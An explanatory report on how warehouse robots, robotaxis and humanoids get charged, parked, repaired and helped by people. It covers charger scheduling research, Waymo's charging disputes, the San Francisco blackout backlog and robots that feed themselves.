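In *Time-Ordered Ad-hoc Resource Sharing for Independent Robotic Agents*, Chakravarty and Grey (2024) propose that robots book chargers in advance. A robot might request either charger 1 from 3:00 to 4:00 or charger 2 from 3:20 to 4:20, with a penalty for each option, such as the distance to drive. The algorithm first checks whether any set of bookings satisfies every robot, then searches for a set with a lower total penalty.

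### How many chargers a fleet needs

No method of sharing can make up for having too few chargers. Suppose that a robot uses 10% of its charge in an hour of work and regains 60% in an hour of charging. Over a long period it must gain as much as it uses, so it needs one hour of charging for every six hours of work:

share of time charging = 10 / (10 + 60) = 1/7

In a fleet of 100, an average of 14.3 robots will be charging at any moment, so the fleet needs at least 15 chargers, which leaves almost no spare capacity. If one charger broke, the other 14 could restore 840 percentage points of charge an hour, enough to keep 84 robots working instead of about 86. This calculation leaves out the time robots spend driving to the charger and docking, so a real warehouse would need more than 15.

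Fifteen chargers are enough on average, but the robots may not arrive evenly. Suppose all 100 start the day fully charged, do similar work and reach 20% at the same time. Each needs an hour to charge to 80%, and only 15 can charge at once.

| Hours since the fleet reached 20% | Charging | Waiting | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 15 | 85 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| 6 to 7 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

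The last ten robots wait six hours. The average wait is almost three hours, and the fleet loses 285 robot-hours of work.

If nothing else changes, this happens only once. The first 15 robots leave the chargers after an hour, work for six, and return at hour seven, just as the last ten finish charging. The queue has staggered their charging times, so from then on each group finds the chargers free. But if the operator charges every robot overnight, they all start the next morning with equal charge again.

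### Staggering the robots

An operator can avoid the queue by starting the robots at different charge levels. In the example, seven groups could begin at 20%, 30% and so on up to 80%, so one group would reach the chargers each hour.

In *The Persistent Robot Charging Problem for Long-Duration Autonomy*, Kumar, Lee and colleagues (2024) calculate the charge level at which each robot should start so that a fleet of differing robots needs as few chargers as possible. They divide time into slots, and each robot repeats a cycle of charging for a fixed number of slots and then working for a fixed number. An integer program, an optimisation whose unknowns are whole numbers, chooses where in its cycle each robot starts.

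The pattern for the whole fleet repeats only when all the robots are at the start of their cycles at the same time. Three robots with cycles of 10, 11 and 12 minutes take 660 minutes to start together again, but shortening the 11-minute cycle to 10 reduces that to 60. Kumar and colleagues shorten cycles in this way to make the problem smaller. In one test with ten robots, cutting cycles by up to 10% reduced the repeating pattern from 11,592 slots to 504. The robots also had charge in reserve, because they came back before their batteries were empty.

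When there are too few chargers, the program chooses which robots to use. In a simulation with seven drones and two chargers, it used only three of the drones. Together they flew for 58 minutes in each 36-minute cycle, an average of 1.6 drones in the air at a time. Kumar and colleagues also simulated a drone that was due at a charger at minute 1 but arrived at minute 3. Under the original schedule, it would have waited until minute 10. The program rescheduled it to charge immediately, without moving any other drone in the schedule.

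A schedule like this depends on knowing each robot's charging and working times in advance. Naveed, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *meSch*, make the decision during the mission instead, for drones that share a single charger. Every second or so, their software sorts the drones by remaining flight time. The drone with the least time comes first, and the one k places behind it must satisfy this rule:

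remaining flight time > T_R + T_E + k × T_δ

The drones are ranked by remaining flight time, lowest first. Each must have more than enough to reach the charger and last until the next decision, plus one required gap between visits for every drone ranked ahead of it. If any drone breaks this rule, the one with the least flight time goes to charge immediately. In a test with three real drones, the time to reach the charger was 18 seconds, the time until the next decision was 1.5 seconds and the required gap was 15 seconds. The second drone therefore needed more than 34.5 seconds of flight time and the third more than 49.5. If all three had 49 seconds left, one would go early, while it still had plenty of energy, so that the others would not have to wait later.

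Naveed and colleagues simulated four drones with identical batteries sharing a charger. The drones made eight charging visits, none of which overlapped, and no drone fell below its minimum energy. An earlier method, based only on each drone's own energy, twice brought all four back at once. When the researchers kept their rule about gaps between visits but removed their energy check, the visits still did not overlap, but drones fell below the minimum four times. In a larger simulation, 40 drones returned to a fixed charger with about 3% of their charge left.

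These results are weak evidence of how many robots one charger can support, because charging was instantaneous in every test. With the warehouse figures, T_δ would be at least an hour. A robot works for six hours as its battery falls from 80% to 20%, so one charger could support about seven robots, the same ratio as before.

The method also relied on one central computer to keep the drones apart. Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions*, added a fail-safe planner that can bring the drones back safely if that computer stops working.

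### Letting robots bid

Robots can also divide work by auction. In *Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Persistent Tasks*, Latif, Gui and colleagues (2021) simulated five robots that collected items and shared two chargers. Each idle robot subtracted the energy needed to fetch each item from the item's value, then broadcast its best result to its neighbours as a bid. The highest bidder for an item fetched it. A separate planner predicted each robot's charge over the coming rounds of charging and sent the robot with the lowest charge to a charger at the last safe moment.

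The simpler system used for comparison sent each robot to the nearest item and charged it between fixed battery levels of 30% and 60%.

| Average result | Fixed levels | Auction and planner | With a way out of deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots still running, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Items collected | 51.6 | 61.9 | 65.9 |
| Seconds spent going to chargers | 3,058 | 3,523 | 4,539 |

Most of the improvement in survival came from the last change, which concerned collision avoidance rather than energy. Robots avoiding a collision could block each other and stand still while their batteries drained, so the researchers had them back away at slightly random angles. The auction and planner accounted for more of the extra items than this change did. Travel time to chargers rose by half, although Latif and colleagues had aimed to reduce it.

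Other researchers auction charging time. Kumar and colleagues note that these auctions can include drones whose charging and flying times are unknown in advance, but do not guarantee that a charger will be available when a drone needs one. A fleet with a single owner has less use for such an auction because the owner already has the data. *Battery charge state based mission assignment for autonomous mobile robots* (2025), an Amazon patent, describes a central coordinator that scores each pairing of robot and job using the robot's charge, its battery health and the estimated time to complete the job. Jobs in the patent range from about 30 feet to more than 1,000, so a robot without enough charge for a long trip may still complete several short ones. The patent does not show that Amazon uses the method.

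### Swapping batteries and topping up

A robot can get back to work sooner if it swaps its battery for a charged one instead of waiting to recharge. *Battery Swap*, a product page from Ocado Intelligent Automation, the British online grocer's technology business, describes a robotic arm that changes a robot's battery in less than a minute. Each robot gets a swap about every two hours. A station charges ten batteries at once, each in 12 minutes, and supports up to 100 robots.

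One hundred robots that each need a charged battery every two hours need 50 batteries an hour, which is exactly what ten charging positions supply at 12 minutes per battery. A one-minute swap every two hours is consistent with Ocado's statement that its robots are in service for more than 99% of operating hours.

Swapping saves the robots time but does not reduce the number of charging positions. If the robots stayed with their batteries, each would charge for 12 minutes in every 132, so 100 robots would still need ten positions. Swapping also makes every robot depend on one arm, which at full load could be busy for up to 50 minutes an hour. Some operators avoid the swapping machinery. Oitzman, in *Power Management for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes workers changing batteries between shifts, and fleets with enough extra robots that some are always charging.

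Short top-up charges, like those of Proteus and the OTTO robots, reduce queueing time without changing the number of chargers. In the 100-robot example, a ten-minute charge restores 10%, enough for an hour's work. The fleet still needs 15 chargers, but if all the robots arrive together, the last group waits one hour instead of six. However, each robot makes six times as many trips to the chargers. If a round trip takes six minutes, a robot that tops up loses six minutes for every hour of work, while one that charges from 20% to 80% loses six minutes for every six hours.

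### Charging policies that learn

Engineers can also have software learn when to charge robots. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward, so when the robots charge depends on what the designer rewards. Rewarding stored energy could keep a robot on its dock, as in the previous section, and in a fleet that robot would also block a charger. Rewarding each robot only for its own completed jobs would not penalize it for keeping others off a charger. An operator could keep full robots from blocking chargers without changing the reward by having the fleet manager send each robot away at a set charge level.

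Kumar and colleagues discuss a 2019 charger auction by Shin, Kim and Levorato that uses deep learning. They object that, like the other auctions they discuss, it does not guarantee a free charger.

Robots that do no learning can still occupy chargers unnecessarily. DDDWY had set a robot to park after each task if its battery was high enough, but the robot kept returning to its charging point. A developer first blamed the 100% charging target, which would send any idle robot with less than a full battery to charge. Further tests showed that the "park" setting also sent a robot to its charging point. This happened because the software had no way to give each robot a separate place to park, though an observer might have thought the robot was hoarding energy.

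### When a charger starts a fire

In February 2019, a fire that started while a robot was charging destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England, where more than 500 robots collected groceries from the top of large storage grids. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the night from security footage. Electrical arcing during charging started the fire at 1:41 a.m. The air-sampling smoke detection system did not detect it, and an engineer saw the fire at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Nobody called the fire service until about an hour after the fire began.

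The grids were not designed for people to enter, and firefighters could not reach the seat of the fire. It burned for four days. According to the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire*, Ocado put the cost at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs.

The BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that an electrical fault in a charging unit set fire to the plastic lid on top of a robot. Ocado removed the lids from its robots and added smoke detectors and heat sensors. It told Logistics Manager that the lids had served no practical purpose and that it had used that first-generation charger only at Andover. A collision between three robots started another fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse in 2021, which damaged less than 1% of the grid.

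The Andover fire was caused by a fault in a charger, so limits on when and for how long a robot charges would not have prevented it. That kind of failure calls for equipment that can detect a fault and cut the power regardless of the fleet manager's schedule. Ocado's battery-swapping stations now monitor the voltage and temperature of each battery and automatically disable any that behave abnormally.

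## How robotaxis get power, parking and human help

Unlike a warehouse company, which keeps its robots, chargers and parking spots inside its own building, a robotaxi company has to share public streets, and sometimes chargers, with other drivers. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco alone by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's need for electricity, space and human help caused trouble in three Californian cities.

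### Who sends the car and who plugs it in

The car, a dispatch system and people on the ground share the work of keeping a robotaxi in service. The car's software does the driving. It chooses the lane and speed, determines whether an intersection is clear, and requests remote assistance when its confidence is low.

The dispatch system sends each car to a rider, a place to wait or a depot. Waymo used this control over its whole San Francisco fleet during a power cut in December 2025. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, the company said it had directed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots "in waves".

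Waymo's electric Jaguar I-PACE cannot plug itself in, so a person has to connect the charging cable. Waymo's two depots in Santa Monica have attendants, and the permits allow them to clean the cars and do light maintenance on site, according to SMDP's *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. Voltera Power runs the lots. Companies have to arrange the land, permits, power supply and staff before a car can charge there.

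Waymo also has to decide how far from its riders the cars should charge. George (2025), in *Waymo Has A Charging Problem*, explains that robotaxi companies try to reduce "deadhead miles", the distance a car drives without a passenger and so without earning money. A car that charges twice a day would drive 60 kilometres a day empty if the depot were 15 kilometres from its riders, but 12 if it were 3 kilometres away. The longer trips would also use more of the car's charge. A remote industrial site would disturb fewer people, but the company has good reason to choose a site near where people live and go out.

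Robotaxis also need somewhere to park between rides, and nobody reserves a spot for each one in a city, as a warehouse can for its robots. Streetsblog California's *San Diego is latest California city to welcome Waymo* (2025) mentions complaints from Santa Monica about Waymo cars parked overnight on public streets. George writes that in 2024, people living near a San Francisco lot where the cars waited complained that they honked at each other while parking, sometimes at 4 a.m.

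### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On July 4, 2026, a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge drew more than 100,000 people to the area, according to a mayor's office estimate cited in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. Traffic jammed afterwards in the Presidio, the parkland at the San Francisco end of the bridge, and one driver was stuck for two hours. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Crews had to tow the cars that ran out of charge.

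Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of people travelling and unplanned road closures near the fireworks. It said some of its cars drove off when the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery while idling. A spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company's roadside assistance team had "worked quickly" to remove the cars. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that removing them took several hours.

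An electric car uses little energy while standing still, but a robotaxi has to keep its computers and sensors running. Suppose this equipment and the air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts (kW) at any speed, and moving the car takes another 0.15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per kilometre. The battery holds 80 kWh, and the depot is 10 kilometres away. These figures are invented, but they show how much the energy needed to reach the depot depends on traffic.

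| Average speed | Time to depot | Energy to move | Energy for equipment | Total | Share of battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 20 minutes | 1.5 kWh | 1 kWh | 2.5 kWh | 3% |
| 10 km/h | 1 hour | 1.5 kWh | 3 kWh | 4.5 kWh | 6% |
| 3 km/h | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1.5 kWh | 10 kWh | 11.5 kWh | 14% |

A car that set off with 10% charge would easily get home on an ordinary evening, but at 3 kilometres an hour it would run out of charge after about 7 kilometres.

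A robot using Fouad and colleagues' method can speed up when the trip home takes too much energy, but a car in gridlock can't. Its controller can recalculate the energy needed to get home but can't act on the warning. The company has to leave a margin beforehand, by keeping cars with low batteries away from the crowd or by raising the return threshold for the evening. In the example, a car with 20% charge could stand in the jam for more than five hours. The extra 10% is 8 kWh, enough for 32 kilometres of normal driving, so the company has a reason not to reserve it all year.

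Two hours of standing still would use 6 kWh, less than 8% of the battery. Unless the real cars draw far more power than this, the ones that ran out of charge were probably low before the traffic stopped. Neither the cars nor the dispatch system had secured enough energy for a long delay, although heavy traffic was predictable that evening, even if the road closures were not.

### Competing for public chargers in San Diego

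Waymo opened its service to the public in San Diego on September 1, 2026 (KGTV, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026), and expanded its coverage on October 27. Within about a week of the expansion, Hsu (2026) reported in *Waymo fleet crowds San Diego chargers, straining EV access* that electric car owners were complaining that large numbers of robotaxis were using public fast chargers and other drivers had to queue. Local politicians called for tighter oversight of autonomous vehicles. Cimino (2026), in *Voitures autonomes*, described the trouble at the chargers as totally unexpected.

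Both reports come from the trade press, and drivers' complaints don't establish how many stations filled up or for how long. But a fleet could cause queues without using much of the city's total capacity. San Diego had about 290 public fast chargers in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *28 New Fast EV Charging Stalls Launched In San Diego* (2026). Everged Charging's *DC Fast Chargers* (2026) estimates that many electric cars take 20 to 40 minutes to charge from 20% to 80% on such a charger.

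Suppose a company has 200 robotaxis in the city and each charges twice a day for half an hour. The fleet then uses 200 of the 6,960 hours a day that the city's 290 chargers offer, or about 3%. If 20 of the cars finish the evening rush at about the same time and go to the same 28-stall station, they leave eight stalls for everyone else for the next half hour.

Private drivers spread out to some extent because they live in different places and keep different hours, but one dispatch system serving one pattern of demand may send many cars to the same station at once. A queue of warehouse robots is a problem for their owner, while a queue of Waymo cars in San Diego also inconveniences people who have nothing to do with the company.

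No car in this example takes more than it needs for its next few hours of work. Each one uses a charger for as long as a private car would, and it could not start charging on its own, because people have to plug it in and pay. Waymo decides how many cars to put in the city, whether to build its own depots first, and which public stations to use in the meantime. If it doubles the fleet, it will need about twice as much charging, even though the software in each car stays the same.

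Waymo wants to grow. According to Fortune, it was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. A company with that aim can end up competing with the public for chargers even if none of its cars tends to accumulate energy. Preventing this requires a limit on the company. Waymo could cap the number of its cars at any one station, or the station's owner could reserve some stalls for private drivers. Lowering the cars' charging target would do much less, because they would need to recharge sooner.

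### A fight over night-time charging in Santa Monica

Waymo has its own depots in Santa Monica, west of Los Angeles, and the neighbours object to them. In *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*, Ferris (2026) calls this the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging.

Voltera obtained permits for two lots on Broadway, and Waymo began using the lots in November 2024 for cars that serve the greater Los Angeles area. According to SMDP's summary of Waymo's legal complaint, the city issued the permits in October 2023 and explicitly allowed a fleet of autonomous vehicles to charge there 24 hours a day.

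From early 2025, the city received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people about noise, light and traffic. The cars beeped when they reversed, and the city said in a letter to the companies that neighbours had heard as many as 85 beeps in a row. Late on November 2, 2025, dozens of cars lined the whole length of an alley beside one of the lots. Attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them, and the city said the queue could have blocked an emergency vehicle.

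The city council voted 6–0 that month to demand that the lots close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo refused and sued in mid-December, asking the court to declare that its permits covered overnight charging and that the lots were not a public nuisance. It also relied on a California law that limits cities' power to obstruct charging stations. The city countersued a week later.

Waymo said that new software had cut the noise of the cars' reversing beeps by more than 90%. Another update, in December, was meant to turn off the cars' lights during charging and reduce long waits outside the lots by more than half. The company also stopped staff from vacuuming cars between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. It said that one resident had caused about 15% of the reported congestion by deliberately obstructing the entrances, and noted that the city had written in September that noise complaints had "subsided".

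On July 27, 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, banning Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. In a ruling quoted in Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, he accepted that the parties had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic, but found that they had not eliminated the nuisance. He also found it reasonably probable that the city would win its case. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), the court concluded that the harm to residents outweighed the harm to Waymo, because the company could still offer rides at night in cars charged during the day.

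Waymo disagrees on that last point, saying that overnight charging is essential to keep the fleet ready across its Los Angeles service area. A seven-hour overnight ban would leave 17 hours a day for charging. If the lots were busy around the clock, Waymo would need 24/17, or about 1.4 times, as many chargers to deliver the same energy. If they had spare capacity in the daytime, it would need fewer extra chargers or none, but more cars would be off the road when riders wanted them.

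The judge refused to suspend the ban while Waymo appealed (*Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging*, 2026), so the company asked a higher court. According to a city statement in SMDP's *Waymo wins temporary appeal* (2026), the California Court of Appeal temporarily suspended the ban on August 14, before hearing the city's side, and Waymo told the city it would resume overnight work that evening.

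In September the appeal court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. The order only stays the earlier ruling, although Hall (2026), who quotes the order in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*, writes that the court "overturned" it. A stay pauses enforcement and leaves the trial judge's findings in place, as the City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) explained about the August order. After the September order, Waymo could charge cars on Broadway all night, but the appeal and the nuisance claim were both still undecided.

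The neighbours complained about things the cars did, such as beeping, flashing their lights and filling the alley. Waymo could change all of these with software, and did so within months. The cars had no part in the decision to keep the lots open at night. If anyone in Santa Monica acquired and defended a resource, it was Waymo and Voltera, which sought the land and permits and went to court when the city tried to take away seven hours of use a day. Their actions may be lawful and reasonable, and Waymo can argue that the city is going back on its own permits.

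### When too many cars asked for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they first request remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until somebody answers.

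This worked for the first few hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). From about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation came in much faster than usual, and the remote workers fell behind. Cars stopped at intersections, some in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo can't store remote assistance the way it stores charge in a battery, so a worker's idle time at noon can't reduce a backlog at 6 p.m. If a company has ten remote workers and each request takes a worker one minute, they can answer 600 requests an hour. With 1,000 cars on the road, each making one request for every two hours of driving, the company would get 500 requests an hour and nobody would wait long.

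If each car instead makes one request for every hour of driving, the fleet starts out making 1,000 an hour, and a backlog builds up. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the backlog stops growing once 400 cars are standing still. The other 600 then make 600 requests an hour, exactly as many as the workers can answer. In general, the number of cars standing still settles at:

W = N − C / r

N is the number of cars, C is the number of requests the workers can answer in an hour, and r is the number of requests each car makes per hour of driving. If the result is zero or less, there is no lasting backlog.

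| Requests per hour of driving | Cars standing still | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | very few | short |
| 0.75 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 700 | 70 minutes |

In this example, which again uses invented figures, a fleet can go from almost no delay to hundreds of stopped cars when the rate of requests doubles. Real traffic would make this worse, since a stopped car holds up others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He wrote that freeing them might mean helping particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while another is still stopped in front of it.

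The company had a second queue on its telephone line for emergency services. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing in March 2026 that dispatchers had called the line 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at least one caller waited 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation.

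The mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked that the company take its cars off the streets immediately. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

In the first days, several outside experts suspected that the blackout had disrupted mobile networks and cut the cars off from the remote workers. Waymo has since consistently blamed the backlog of requests. The two explanations could both be true, and outsiders have little data to tell them apart. At a conference held by the state regulator in January, Waymo acknowledged "a small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo did not say how many cars had stalled.

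Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing assistance at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. The formula supports his view, since at one request per hour of driving, taking 400 of the 1,000 cars off the road early would have prevented a lasting backlog without new software or extra staff.

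Each car's software requested remote assistance without any instruction from the dispatch system, whereas the cars did not seek the chargers in San Diego or the land in Santa Monica themselves. Stopping to ask is a cautious choice for a single car under uncertainty, and a stopped car is often close to its minimal risk condition. The harm came from hundreds of cars following the same cautious rule while sharing a small number of helpers. Each car requested a person's confirmation before acting and waited for that decision, rather than reserving help for later use.

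Waymo's main remedy was to update the software across its fleet so that the cars would cross dark intersections "more decisively" and request human checks less often. This lowers r in the formula and so reduces the backlog, but a car will sometimes go ahead where it would previously have waited for a person to check. The company could have kept the checks and hired more people to make them, but most of those people would have had little to do on a normal day. Hiring more people would also not have settled every objection to remote assistance. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi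 Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

"Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Sam Cooper of Waymo told the hearing. He said the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events and plans to update its training for emergency crews. When a car can't move at all, remote advice doesn't help and somebody has to go to it. During the blackout, that was often a police officer or firefighter. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relies too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars. Waymo doesn't employ those crews, and the rest of the city also needs them in a blackout or an earthquake.

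## How robots get repaired, and experiments with robots that feed themselves

Robots are much better at finding their own faults than at fixing them, so people still do most of the repair work. After a tow truck brings a broken-down robotaxi back to its depot, for example, a person has to repair it.

### From fault code to repair

The German car industry's association, VDA (2026), publishes VDA 5050, a standard for messages between mobile robots and a fleet manager. The standard sorts faults into four levels by what the robot can still do.

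| Level | Example | Current order | New orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dirty laser scanner | Continues | Accepts |
| Urgent | Low battery | Continues | Accepts |
| Critical | Object to pick up is missing | Stops driving | Accepts |
| Fatal | Robot has lost track of its position | Stops driving | Cannot take any until a person intervenes |

A low battery is urgent, but the robot can keep working and even take new orders. In normal operation the fleet manager has full control, so it has to respond to the low-battery message by sending the robot to charge.

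A robot with a fault, however serious, must keep its order until the fleet manager cancels it or puts the robot into hibernation, or until the robot changes to a mode such as "service". In service mode, authorised staff can reconfigure the robot, and the fleet manager must not send it any orders. If Akio-Ki's withdrawn robot had been in this mode, a fleet manager that followed the standard could not have sent it to charge. The robot leaves service mode with no order, so it stays idle until the fleet manager gives it a new one.

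In warehouses built by AutoStore, robots run along the top of a grid of stacked bins. AutoStore's product page *Reliability* describes software that constantly checks the system for faults and tries to resolve them. If it can't resolve a fault, it can close off the affected part of the grid and keep the rest running. A special robot can fetch overfilled bins.

After that, a technician takes over. Merkle's *AutoStore Level 1 Troubleshooting* lists the steps for staff at warehouses that Kardex supplies. They read the event log, look up the fault code to narrow the search, wipe dirt off the robot's wheels and track sensors with a lint-free cloth, and check for loose connections. If the fault keeps coming back, they take the robot off the grid for a closer inspection and call Kardex.

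AutoStore's software can also create a maintenance work order before anything breaks, when a robot's usage passes a set level. This works like a return threshold for wear. Kardex's *Preventive Maintenance Procedures for AutoStore R5 Robots* describes part of the maintenance. The technician takes the robot offline with a switch on its control panel, looks for frayed cord in the belts, and has the robot lift a bin holding two 15-kilogram weights while checking for noise or stuttering.

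AutoStore reports an average of more than 3,000 hours between failures. If that figure is for a single robot, one working around the clock breaks down about once every four months, and a fleet of 100 has a failure about every 30 hours. A large warehouse therefore needs technicians close by even if its robots are reliable.

A work order requests labour but doesn't buy anything. The robot maker ABB sells a monitoring service that uses data from a robot to predict which parts are likely to fail, and when, so that the customer can buy spares in time. The customer decides whether to spend the money. A company could let its software order a new gearbox automatically, but somebody would then have to limit how much the software could spend.

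### Home docks and robotaxi depots

Many newer robot vacuums have docks that empty the dust bin, and some docks also wash the mop pads and refill the water tank. Most of these chores still leave the owner with some work. The dock sucks the dust into a bag, which the owner has to replace. If the bag holds 30 binfuls, an owner who used to empty the bin daily would replace the bag monthly. Somebody also has to pour away the dirty water and cut the hair out of the brush.

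Robotaxis need much more attention. In the early days of its Phoenix service, Waymo (2018) compared its technicians' regular maintenance checks to a plane's pre-flight checks. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) gives a more detailed account, based on an interview for the magazine Bay Area Current with an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) retells much of the interview in French.

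While the cars charge, the contractor and other "handlers" check them and clean their sensors. A work phone lists the problems with each car, and the handler follows a set procedure, such as stopping a spinning laser scanner to inspect and clean it. The contractor said the technical side of the job was largely switching the car off and then on again 30 minutes later. Sometimes a car stays put until a handler moves it forward a few centimetres. Cars with harder problems go to mechanics in a separate workshop. Before a car leaves to pick up riders, the handlers check that it has gone back into autonomous mode.

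This is one worker's account, in a magazine openly hostile to Waymo. But the company also stresses how much work people do. In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, Burleigh (2026) reports that co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana argues people will still have to change the tires and calibrate the sensors. The magazine wants to show that the cars are less autonomous than Waymo advertises, while Mawakana wants to show that they create jobs, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. According to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, each depot has about 70 workers, and the handlers earn $29 an hour.

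Even a trivial fault can require human help. If a passenger leaves a robotaxi's door open, somebody has to close it before the car can leave. In Los Angeles, Waymo has used Honk, an app for hiring tow trucks, to find people to do this, and some drivers have earned as much as $24 for shutting a door, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo called the problem "not too common".

Waymo is trying to automate some of the depot work. It has advertised for a machine learning engineer to work on exterior cleaning, sensor calibration and maintenance checks. These tasks are much the same for every car, which makes them easier to automate than diagnosing why a particular car won't move.

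### Humanoids that change their own batteries

In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTECH announced the Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot that can change its own battery. UBTECH says the change takes up to three minutes. The robot has two batteries and can run on one, so it stays on while it replaces the other. According to China Daily (2025), the second battery also lets the robot keep working if the first one fails.

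UBTECH publishes little about how its robot ranks charging against work. Its product page says only that the robot chooses between swapping its battery and charging it "according to the task priorities". Presumably a robot with urgent work takes the three-minute swap, while one with time to spare plugs in. UBTECH does not give the battery level at which the robot returns for a swap or charge, or say whether an urgent task can delay that return.

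The American company Boston Dynamics has since given its Atlas humanoid the same ability. According to a Boston Dynamics (2026) specification sheet, a battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting, while a swap takes three minutes and a recharge takes 90 minutes. Excluding the walk to the station, a robot that swaps batteries can work about 99% of the time, compared with 73% for one that waits to recharge. In its launch announcement, Boston Dynamics says that Atlas changes its batteries when they run low and then gets "right back to work". The company doesn't specify what level counts as low, or explain what Atlas does with a heavy part it is already carrying.

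People still repair Atlas. The Decoder reports that all of the robot's limbs can come off and go back on in under five minutes. Boston Dynamics offers a certification for customers who want to do their own repairs. Atlas changes its battery several times a day, so automating that job saves far more labour than automating limb changes, which are rare.

Neither robot is in wide use yet. UBTECH announced in November 2025 that it had begun mass production, with orders worth more than 800 million yuan. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says the company's partnerships with technology giants have so far been limited to pilots and concept testing. The first Atlas customer is Hyundai, which owns most of Boston Dynamics.

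A humanoid that changes its own battery can handle its power supply in a way that a robot vacuum can't. But as the makers describe them, both robots get their power from a station that the customer has installed, so changing batteries doesn't provide a new source of energy.

### Robots that find their own fuel

Some researchers have tried to build robots that get energy from their surroundings. A team in Bristol, England, built the EcoBot series to run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and pass electrons to an electrode. The electrons can power a circuit as they flow through it to a second electrode, where they usually combine with oxygen.

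Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues designed EcoBot-II to run on dead insects. In endurance tests it ran for 12 days, moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending a radio report about every 14 minutes. Moving towards light helped Walter's tortoises reach their energy supply, but it did not do this for EcoBot-II, because people put in its food.

The robot in *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) came closer to feeding itself. It had an artificial digestive system and was designed to collect food and water and get rid of its own waste. It ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure required a person to intervene. The robot had a supply of fuel throughout, so the test is better evidence that it could digest food than that it could find food in the wild.

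The main obstacle is power. *Microbial fuel cells* (Santoro, Arbizzani and colleagues, 2017), a review that one of EcoBot's designers co-wrote, reports that these cells produce orders of magnitude less energy than chemical ones. The review *Bioinspired robots can foster nature conservation* (2023) adds that robots powered this way need a nutrient-rich liquid to feed on, and that bacteria or fungi can infect the cells. EcoBot remains a laboratory demonstration. CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that its designers later turned to urine as a fuel.

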